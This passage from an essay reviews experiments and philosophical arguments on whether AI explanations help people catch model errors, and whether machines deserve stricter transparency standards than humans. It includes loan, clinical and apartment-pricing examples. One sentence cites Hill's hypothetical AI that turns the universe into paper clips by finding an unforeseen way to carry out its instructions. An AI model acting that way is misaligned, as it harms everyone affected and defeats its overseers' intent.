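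The wrong ratings surprised people and reduced their trust, from an average of 2.97 to 2.53 out of 5. Participants also departed from them by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for the accurate ratings. A statistical analysis suggested that surprise accounted for the whole fall in trust. This is plausible, but the researchers asked about surprise and trust at the same time, with one question each. People who had already decided that a rating was wrong may have reported both surprise and lower trust.

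The charts did not make the errors more surprising. Seeing them had almost no correlation with reported trust (−0.04), though people who saw them felt they understood the system better. But when the system's rating was wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to that rating than people who did not. The researchers had not planned this analysis as a test of their main hypotheses, so the result needs replication. If it holds, an explanation can increase reliance on a wrong output without increasing trust, and a study that measured only trust would miss the harm.

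Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may have persuaded people, as in the diet-app study. Their experiment can't establish this, because the charts also had content, which was wrong in the same direction as the ratings. The charts gave anyone who believed them five more reasons to think badly of the applicant. A third group, shown an empty explanation instead of the chart, would have helped to show whether participants were responding to the presence of an explanation or to its content.

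## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes

The last promise of XAI is that explanations will help people make better decisions. For a loan officer, this requires appropriate reliance on the model, which means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. An explanation that makes the officer accept more advice, whether right or wrong, reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. The officer's overall accuracy can rise even as overreliance increases.

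Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and a model predicts whether each applicant will repay. The model is right in 80 cases. Because the only possible answers are yes and no, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the officer the right answer. Without explanations, the officer accepts 85% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer accepts 95% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones.

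| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |

With explanations, the officer makes two more correct decisions by overriding the model less often, but is no better at telling good advice from bad. The officer now catches 2 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8, and still makes fewer correct decisions than the 80 the model would have made alone. A researcher who looked only at the last row would see the gain and conclude that explanations helped.

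To beat the model, the officer has to reject more pieces of wrong advice than of right advice. Right advice is four times as common here, so the officer's rejection rate for wrong advice has to be more than four times the rate for right advice. The officer rejects 40% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice without explanations, a ratio of about 2.7, and 10% and 5% with them, a ratio of 2. Both ratios are below four.

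One kind of error may also cost more than the other. If accepting wrong advice costs the bank twice as much as rejecting right advice, the officer's errors cost 36 units without explanations (12 × 2 + 12) and 40 with them (18 × 2 + 4). The explanations then leave the bank worse off, even though the officer is more accurate with them.

Researchers ran most of the experiments that shaped this debate between about 2018 and 2023, often with simulated systems or models much weaker than those of 2026. These experiments are still the main evidence on how people respond to AI advice that comes with an explanation.

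### Comparing explanations with a confidence score

Early studies often reported that people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed such studies and found that in each case the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, they can gain a lot by deferring to it, and they have few chances to correct it.

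Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest saw explanations as well. For reviews, the explanations were words or phrases highlighted by LIME or by one of the researchers. For logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

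The confidence score makes this a demanding test, because it is easy to provide and already signals when to be careful. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over the confidence score, even when a human expert had written them.

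On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The loan table shows the same pattern, but here it doesn't show up in the averages. Only 8 of the 50 beer reviews came with wrong advice, so a large increase in overreliance could barely change the average.

Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on that task and so learned to ignore it. The researchers also tried explanations that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

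### A model that people can read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself. Their results therefore can't be blamed on unfaithful explanations, which is how critics of post hoc methods might account for the results with LIME. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of its inputs. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

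In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it best if understanding is measured as an ability. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

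The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its price by $700,000, far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the model's weights could have noticed this, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who did not see the weights. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

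In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned for people who got no warning, but not for people who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment.

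These results count against Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with interpretable models, at least if the purpose is to help users catch errors in individual cases. The explanation was complete and perfectly faithful, yet it made people worse at catching such errors. However, the researchers knew which apartment to invent because they had found the flaw by reading the model's weights. A readable model helps people who are looking for its faults, but someone busy pricing apartments may not be doing that.

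### Clinicians and a biased model

Online workers who price apartments have little at stake and no training. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time.

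They then assessed six patients with an AI model's predictions. The model was standard for three patients and systematically biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were images showing what the model had relied on, and the other 231 to see only the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
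|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanations | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanations | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions caused the 9.1-point drop in the last row, and clinicians who saw them without explanations lost even more. Comparing the two biased conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Clinicians with explanations did 2.3 points better, but the difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have made matters slightly worse, or they may have undone more than half of the damage. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that they helped, but it doesn't show that they were useless.

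The result is still striking because the explanations should have revealed the model's flaws. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong information and to stop relying on it. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, which lowered specificity.

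A highlighted patch of an X-ray is harder to interpret than the word "Posting", which exposed the faulty newsgroup classifier. The clinicians also had to make a diagnosis, while people inspecting the classifier had no other task. The clinician study was a web survey, so clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully, or might have even less time.

Other medical studies show why experiments should also test the AI's prediction without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, judged only eight of its studies to be at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the map did not. A researcher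 who compared only the first and last figures would have credited the explanation with an improvement of six points.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but its participants received only correct advice. In the loan table's terms, the study measured only the acceptance of right advice, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would have received a perfect score.

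### Making people think first

If people overlook the evidence in an explanation because they have other things to do, a designer could try to make them pay attention. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick decisions. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases and gave figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity of flavour.

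Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or decide for themselves before seeing them. The analysis covered 199 people. These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanations shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
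| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The forcing functions also didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that people who had to think first did somewhat worse when it was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). They seem to have become more sceptical of advice in general, as well as better at spotting bad advice.

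Every group that had the AI's help also had its explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations themselves increased or reduced overreliance. It does show that the way people receive an explanation matters. The benefits were uneven. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

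Forcing functions also slow people down. A 30-second wait on each application would add 20 minutes to an officer's review of forty, and a bank that bought the model to save time might soon remove the wait.

### Trust, responsibility and odd-looking explanations

People may also pay attention to an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied this with 200 people who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs until half of the advice was wrong. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

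The study counted how often participants changed their answers, which is a stricter measure than how often they agreed with the AI. Someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

People who found the system more transparent switched more often in both directions. For harmful switches, Matschak and colleagues split this association into three parts. Perceived transparency was itself associated with fewer harmful switches (−0.255 on their standardised scale). But people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more harmful switches (+0.211 and +0.217 respectively). The three parts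 add up to +0.173. On this account, an explanation helps people find faults but also gives them reasons to stop checking for them.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated transparency, competence and responsibility after finishing the task, and those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choices. In the randomised comparison, the correlation between receiving explanations and harmful switches was only 0.105, which is within the range expected by chance in a sample of 200. The study therefore does not establish that explanations made people's decisions worse.

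Explanations can also lead people to rely on an AI too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students a simulated system that labelled pictures of cats and dogs and was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw highlights on ears, eyes and snouts, some saw highlights on background trees or patches of fur, and some saw none. After 40 pictures, the students predicted how the system would do on 50 new ones and estimated its accuracy. Those who had seen trees or patches of fur highlighted underestimated its accuracy at both levels.

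An odd explanation is sometimes a good reason for doubt. It was in the hospital study, but it had little effect there. However, a network may reliably classify dogs by their fur, and a faithful explanation would then look odd and make people distrust good advice. Unlike the clinicians, the students had to rate how well each highlight explained the answer. People who have to judge every explanation will probably react more to odd ones than people who are free to ignore them.

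### When the answer is cheap to check

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and giving people explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to this.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study with Bansal, offered a reason in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify that the AI's answer is right. Whether it describes the AI's reasoning is beside the point. The argument can be put in steps:

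1. To do better than the AI, a person has to find out which of its answers are wrong.
2. People can always do this by solving the problem themselves, but then the AI has saved them no work.
3. So an explanation is useful for this purpose only if checking the answer with it is easier than solving the problem without it.
4. Most explanations describe what influenced the AI, which seldom makes its answer easier to check.
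5. So most explanations do not help people catch its mistakes.

Some explanations make an AI's answer easy to check. Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if an AI draws its proposed route, anyone can see in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Similarly, in the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, players could check the explanation "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" by looking at the board. But a loan officer can't use a SHAP chart of a model's inputs to determine whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld think most decisions are more like the loan than the maze.

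The hypothesis fits the apartment experiments well. The weights described the model completely but did not show whether the price was right. The warning about the odd combination of rooms identified the reason for doubt, even though it described nothing in the model. The hypothesis also fits the logic questions, because people can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and judging the argument may take as much work as answering the question.

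Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was and how large the reward was for a correct answer, and all three affected overreliance. Explanations reduced it when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. On this view, people who ignore an explanation are often making a reasonable choice about whether checking is worth the effort. If so, a bank could reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check or by rewarding officers who catch errors.

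The strongest results in favour of XAI come from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues had factory workers look for defects in electronic products and radiologists look for lesions in chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image behind it. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory task and 4.7 points in the medical task. The usual objections to positive studies don't apply, because the participants were experts doing realistic work and the comparison was with the same AI without explanations.

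Fok and Weld's hypothesis fits this result too, because a worker who sees a heat map over a soldered joint can inspect the joint. It can also explain the result for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, who saw similar images. A clinician can check whether a lesion is visible at a marked spot, but no single spot on an X-ray shows whether heart failure or pneumonia is making a patient breathless. However, this explanation comes after the fact, and the hypothesis can fit any result if we call a task easy to verify whenever explanations work and hard whenever they fail. To test it, researchers have to measure how much effort checking takes before they measure the decisions, or vary that effort deliberately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

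Another positive result is harder to explain by verification alone. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes cases in which lay readers of radiology reports and the AI were both wrong at first, but the readers switched to the right answer when they saw the AI's explanation for its wrong one. Verification would only have shown them that the AI was wrong. The explanation may have drawn their attention to a passage that they then understood better than the AI had.

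Language models can explain almost any answer fluently, including wrong ones, so it matters more whether an explanation helps people check the answer or only persuades them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let readers check an answer outside the model, and readers can recognize a contradiction as a sign of error without knowing the subject.

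Afroogh and colleagues also want verification to replace explanation, but by verification they mean that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify how well it performs without claiming to explain how it works. This would suit lending, where nobody can verify a prediction on the day it is made but a bank can check a thousand of them two years later. However, the loan officer still would not know which of today's applications the model has got wrong.

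### Why users' ratings miss these effects

Many evaluations of XAI still ask users how helpful they found an explanation, or how much they liked or trusted the system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such ratings with people's decisions. Participants judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar.

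Explanations helped somewhat in this study. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations, which was still no better than the AI by itself. Explanations using photographs and ingredient lists led to similar accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the ingredient lists. Yet with the ingredient lists, 65% of people said they trusted the AI more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it.

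The ratings also depended on what people were doing. When Buçinca and colleagues asked a separate group to predict the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions, 62% preferred the AI with the photographs. People can make a decision without reading an AI's explanations, but they have to study them to predict its output. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to evaluate, so people making decisions accepted the advice without examining the lists, and perhaps took the extra detail as a sign of competence.

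*To Trust or to Think* found the same conflict. When the AI was wrong, people made the best choices with the designs they trusted and liked least. An officer who accepts a wrong prediction usually doesn't know it, so the mistake doesn't lower the officer's opinion of the explanation, but an officer who catches a mistake notices the work it takes and finds it tiresome.

When Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were no more accurate. The gaps in perceived usefulness were similar on the other two tasks. Participants were told after every decision whether they had been right, so ignorance of their own errors cannot fully explain why more of them found the help useful. Highlights and short arguments may make a review or a logic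 question easier to work through, and people can reasonably find that useful even if they catch no more of the AI's mistakes.

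## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

Since explanations often fail to help people catch an AI's mistakes, some philosophers ask why anyone should require them. They suggest that it may be unfair to hold a bank's model to a stricter standard than its loan officers, or that it may be enough to show that a model works, as with a drug.

### The double-standard argument

In 2018, a committee of the UK's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human officials do not meet this standard either. Their argument is roughly as follows:

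1. Human decision-makers are opaque too, because the reasons they state often omit or misdescribe what produced their decisions.
2. People accept those stated reasons as sufficient, even for decisions about bail or parole.
3. AI systems can give explanations of a similar kind, such as which facts counted for and against an applicant.
4. The transparency a decision requires should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
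5. So it is inconsistent to demand that machines also reveal their inner workings.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object only to the kind of explanation that some regulators want. Their evidence that human decisions are also opaque comes partly from courts. A review of legal psychology found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and only then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, which leaves much of a judge's reasoning unreviewed.

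Even if all five steps are right, they show only that people treat humans and machines inconsistently. One could remove the inconsistency by asking less of machines or by asking more of judges and loan officers.

### What people know about their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.

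Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by picking a plausible cause. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible. A loan officer who says "I refused because of the default" may be right, but might say the same if the applicant's accent had been the real cause.

In later experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time, they did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that the wording of these reasons differed very little from that of reasons for real choices.

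Critics of Nisbett and Wilson replied that the paper never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the supporting experiments used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed one of those experiments and found clear evidence that participants knew something about what had influenced them. They suggested studying when people have such knowledge instead of whether they have it at all. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says "I liked the knit" may be correctly reporting their motivating reason, the judgement they acted on, without knowing that the position of the stockings produced that judgement.

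The stocking experiment is an extreme case because identical stockings give shoppers no good reason to prefer one pair. A loan officer with a file and a written policy has real differences to consider. The evidence supports the claim that human reasons are sometimes rationalizations, which is a problem for anyone who treats them as a gold standard, but it does not show that people are generally as opaque as a large neural network.

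### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Human decisions are also opaque, but they worry people less. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suspected that this is because the illusion of explanatory depth is stronger for human decisions than for algorithmic ones. They asked about 1,200 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half gave their rating before trying to explain the process in detail, and the other half afterwards.

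| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing arthritis from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Before trying to explain a decision, people rated their understanding of the human 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than their understanding of the machine, a large difference. Trying to explain the decision lowered both ratings, but it lowered the rating for the human more. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant in all three cases, though it accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings.

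Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Among those told that people are good at it, trying to explain the decision lowered ratings of understanding by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm (a difference of 0.38 standard deviations). Among the others, ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91 points, a difference that was not significant. The message changed how well participants thought they understood the judge, but not the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first listed ways they differed from a radiologist showed a much smaller illusion of understanding the radiologist (0.36 points instead of 1.06).

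These experiments show overconfidence, but they did not measure what people knew. Someone who imagines being a judge might predict a judge's decisions fairly well, because the two share many concerns, such as keeping violent people off the streets. So the higher rating for humans may be partly deserved. In the recruitment experiment, a gap of 0.8 points remained even after people had tried to explain the decision.

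Bonezzi and colleagues also measured the double standard directly, in three experiments reported in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*. People demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a human, by 0.59 standard deviations for sentencing, 0.73 for recruitment and 0.36 for medical scans. But they wanted explanations from humans too, with averages between 4.73 and 5.43 out of 7. In a further experiment, people said they would trust a decision to reject them for a job more if a recruiter made it than if an algorithm did (4.05 against 2.88). In a statistical analysis, how well they thought they understood each one accounted for about 37% of that difference, so most of it had some other source.

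In a series of experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. After participants tried to explain how skin-cancer scans are assessed, their ratings of their own understanding fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for a doctor but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for an algorithm. Participants who felt they understood the algorithm less were also less willing to use it.

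A short illustrated explanation made people more willing to use the algorithm. In one experiment, willingness rose from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7, level with the doctor. In another, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49 but remained 0.58 below the doctor. Cadario and colleagues also ran two Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times in all. One added that the app checks how similar a mole is to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. People clicked on that advertisement 6.36% of the time, compared with 3.29% for the other (an effect of 0.38 standard deviations).

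That is good for patients if the app is accurate, and Cadario and colleagues note that medical AI often outperforms doctors. But the same sentence could advertise an inaccurate app just as well. The advertising test also didn't include a placebic explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanation's content mattered.

### Whether the two kinds of opacity are alike

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a stricter standard for machines. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and stabilising software that relied on that one sensor pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and goals that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, the software "believed" the nose was too high. That description is true, but an engineer would not learn from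 it that the design needed a second sensor.

People look beyond beliefs and goals to explain some human behaviour as well. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains it better than any desire to insult people. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this, but argue that engineers can inspect and change software far more easily than anyone can a brain, and are therefore more responsible for what the software does. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is valuable in itself, so they have a reason to ask for more of it wherever the trade-offs are reasonable.

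The argument for a stricter standard works well for questions that are easy to answer. A bank can run its model again without the default on an applicant's record, but it can't make a loan officer repeat the original decision without knowing about the default. Machines also have no privacy to protect, as Günther and Kasirzadeh point out, whereas there are limits to how far an employer may probe an employee's mind. The Boeing crash is weaker evidence about neural networks, because engineers had written the software's rules and could read them, while a neural network may offer only a list of weights that nobody can interpret.

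Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. An example would be a network that recognises dogs by combining the colours of pixels in a complicated formula. No belief that a person could state, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to the formula or helps anyone predict the network's outputs. They conclude that people cannot explain such a network in terms of beliefs and must explain it by its design instead. But a description of the design would be useless to someone who has been refused a loan. A more sensible conclusion would be that lenders should not use such a network where they owe people reasons.

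Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that the same standard should apply to both. Hill argues that people and machines are opaque in different ways. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from person to person, change slowly, and are familiar from long experience, while those in AI systems vary with their data, design and goals, and change quickly. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it has found an unforeseen way to carry out its instructions, which no human official would do, however little anyone knows about the official's brain.

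Hill also gives the less dramatic example of a model that might invent new forms of discrimination and hide them better than people do. Cases from earlier in the debate support this, since no doctor would have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, and no librarian would identify atheists by the word "Posting". Hill is too generous in calling human opacity safe, given how long officials have discriminated against minorities, but auditors at least know which human prejudices to look for. Hill acknowledges that the difference would also shrink if a model stayed the same for decades while people studied its decisions. Hill's point is still the most convincing reply to the double-standard argument, because it would hold even if Nisbett and Wilson were right about everything.

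### Testing a system instead of explaining it

Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued almost the opposite about medicine. He concluded that if a system works better than the alternatives, doctors should use it whether or not anyone can explain it.

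London compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood, but doctors had evidence that patients got better. Theories about how treatments work are often incomplete, so an explanation that fits current theory can mislead. London therefore wants hospitals to test AI systems as they test drugs, preferably in randomised trials. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless their benefits make up for their lower accuracy. Some members of the public seem to agree. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

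Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, criticises general principles that require AI to be explicable, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. Many uses of AI are so harmless that nobody needs an explanation. For serious decisions, the "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write them into an ordinary program. So a bank should first have to explain why it uses machine learning for the decision at all, which is close to Kroll's demand that companies justify the systems they adopt.

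The catch is less serious than Robbins suggests, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight to give them. A bank may know that it can use income and past defaults but not race, and still need machine learning to work out how well each combination of income and defaults predicts repayment. An explanation could then reveal that race had affected the predictions anyway.

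Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable, even if nobody can see how it works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists the four sources of evidence they propose for reliability: verification and validation by developers, robustness checks, the model's record of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. Grote calls this a promising programme but finds it vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model that only slightly improves on a very bad predecessor could count as reliable.

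### When conditions change

A drug that worked in a trial will usually work on similar patients elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. But Grote points out that an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. One model for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes outperformed specialists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model could not grade many of the images because they were taken in poor lighting.

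This case shows that good test results may not carry over to a clinic, but it doesn't show that the clinic needed explanations. Staff could see that the system was rejecting images, and the remedy was better lighting. Faults that produce confident wrong answers are more dangerous. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate on their original data but relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders.

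Suppose a hospital tests two such models on 1,000 patients each year, 200 of them infected. The first model flags images with a label that portable X-ray machines print. In the first year, staff use the portable machine for 180 of the infected patients, who are often too ill to move, and for 40 of the others. The second model relies on how the lungs appear, and each year it detects 170 infected patients and wrongly flags 120 uninfected ones. In the second year, the hospital buys more portable machines and uses them for half of the infected patients and half of the others.

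| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Label model: correct results | 940 | 500 |
| Label model: infected patients missed | 20 | 100 |
| Lung model: correct results | 850 | 850 |
| Lung model: infected patients missed | 30 | 30 |

The results of a randomised trial in the first year would favour the label model, and they would be accurate for that year. But the hospital could not tell from them that buying new equipment could ruin the model. A saliency map that highlighted the label would have revealed this risk, provided that the map was faithful and somebody looked at it. Grote thinks such maps are useful for spotting glaring faults of this kind, though not for understanding a whole model.

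Defenders of reliability have two answers. First, the hospital could keep checking the model's results after the trial, and would soon notice the problem because a laboratory test for Covid takes about a day. This would work poorly for lending, where mistakes take years to show, if they ever do. Second, Durán and Jongsma could say that a proper robustness check would include covering the label and seeing whether the result changed. But somebody has to suspect the label before they think of covering it, and an explanation is one way to raise that suspicion.

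Reliability alone is enough to justify using a model when its mistakes are discovered quickly and do little harm in the meantime. Otherwise, developers and auditors need some idea of what the model relies on before anyone uses it. This does not require an explanation for each patient, and image-based explanations of that kind gave little help to the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

### Accuracy in tests and benefit to patients

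Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's assumption that the more accurate system is better for patients. Doctors have to interpret an AI's output and decide whether to act on it. Some reject an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes, although following it would give better results overall. Research suggests that they do this more when they find the algorithm opaque.

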